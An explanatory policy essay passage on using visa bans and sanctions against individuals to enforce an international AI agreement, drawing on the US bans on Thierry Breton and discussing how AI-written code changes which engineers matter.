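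Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused "ideologues in Europe" of coercing American platforms into punishing American opinions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025). Critics in the American technology industry had long argued that the EU's Digital Services Act gives governments too much power to define illegal speech and imposes European standards on American companies, according to Fortune (2025). Paris and Berlin called the bans intimidation. Breton called his a "witch hunt", according to Bahgat's *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules* (2025), and other European critics spoke of "an act of repression", the ABA Journal reports.

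Breton had already left the European Commission, so he could not have reversed its decisions to get his visa back. The bans seem to have been meant to influence other people. TechRepublic reports that the State Department said it could extend the list if more foreigners did "not reverse course".

An AI agreement would put many people in a similar position. Tarn's home government might ban the inspector who found the warehouse, or an outside expert who measured the size of the run. The agreement could forbid members to sanction people for carrying out inspections, as the MIRI draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. Countries outside the agreement, and members that ignored the rule, could still sanction them.

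Who decides on a listing also matters. In the MIRI draft, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can call for sanctions only if both agree. Neither could use the council to punish the other's engineers for political reasons, but each could protect its own. The earlier version has a council of 15 countries that decides by majority, so a country would find it harder to protect its engineers, but a hostile majority could target them. Under both drafts, individual countries may impose visa bans without asking the council. A country that thinks a ban breaks the agreement can raise a dispute, but the listed person cannot.

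An independent panel could review listings by examining the evidence, hearing the listed person and publishing its reasons. Intelligence agencies would dislike showing it their sources, and a government determined to ban someone could ignore its findings. But other members could agree to honour only the listings that the panel upheld, which would extend well-founded bans to many more countries and confine political ones to the country that imposed them.

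### Does one engineer matter when AI writes the code?

When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, some large technology companies claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that April that AI wrote as much as 30% of his company's code, according to a CNBC report that Scher and colleagues cite. Anthropic has since said that Claude writes most of the company's code.

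If Tarn works in the same way, listing its junior engineer would achieve even less, because an AI agent could take over most of her tasks the same afternoon. Investigators would also learn less from the code. It might show that an agent wrote the program that hid the run, but they would still need to find out who told it to.

Even if AI writes most of the code, people still choose which ideas get a thousand chips, notice when a promising result is wrong, and decide whether to break the law. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, who put the number of people he would trust with a huge computing budget at "sub-150". If AI lets each of these people do the work of a large team, persuading one of them to leave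 could matter more than it did in 2025.

But both estimates date from 2025. If AI takes over more of the research as well as the coding, research leads will become easier to replace too, and governments will have more reason to concentrate on the broker who supplies the chips.

A project that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Tarn's secret run might have taken 50 engineers in 2024, any of whom could have talked to an inspector. If AI agents do most of the work, the research lead and a few colleagues may be the only possible witnesses, so offering them immunity becomes more valuable.

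A US listing could also hurt the research lead in a new way, because the ban on services would cut him off from American companies' AI models. A researcher who relies on Claude for most of his code would immediately become much less productive, unless Tarn's own model or one that anyone can download is good enough to replace it.
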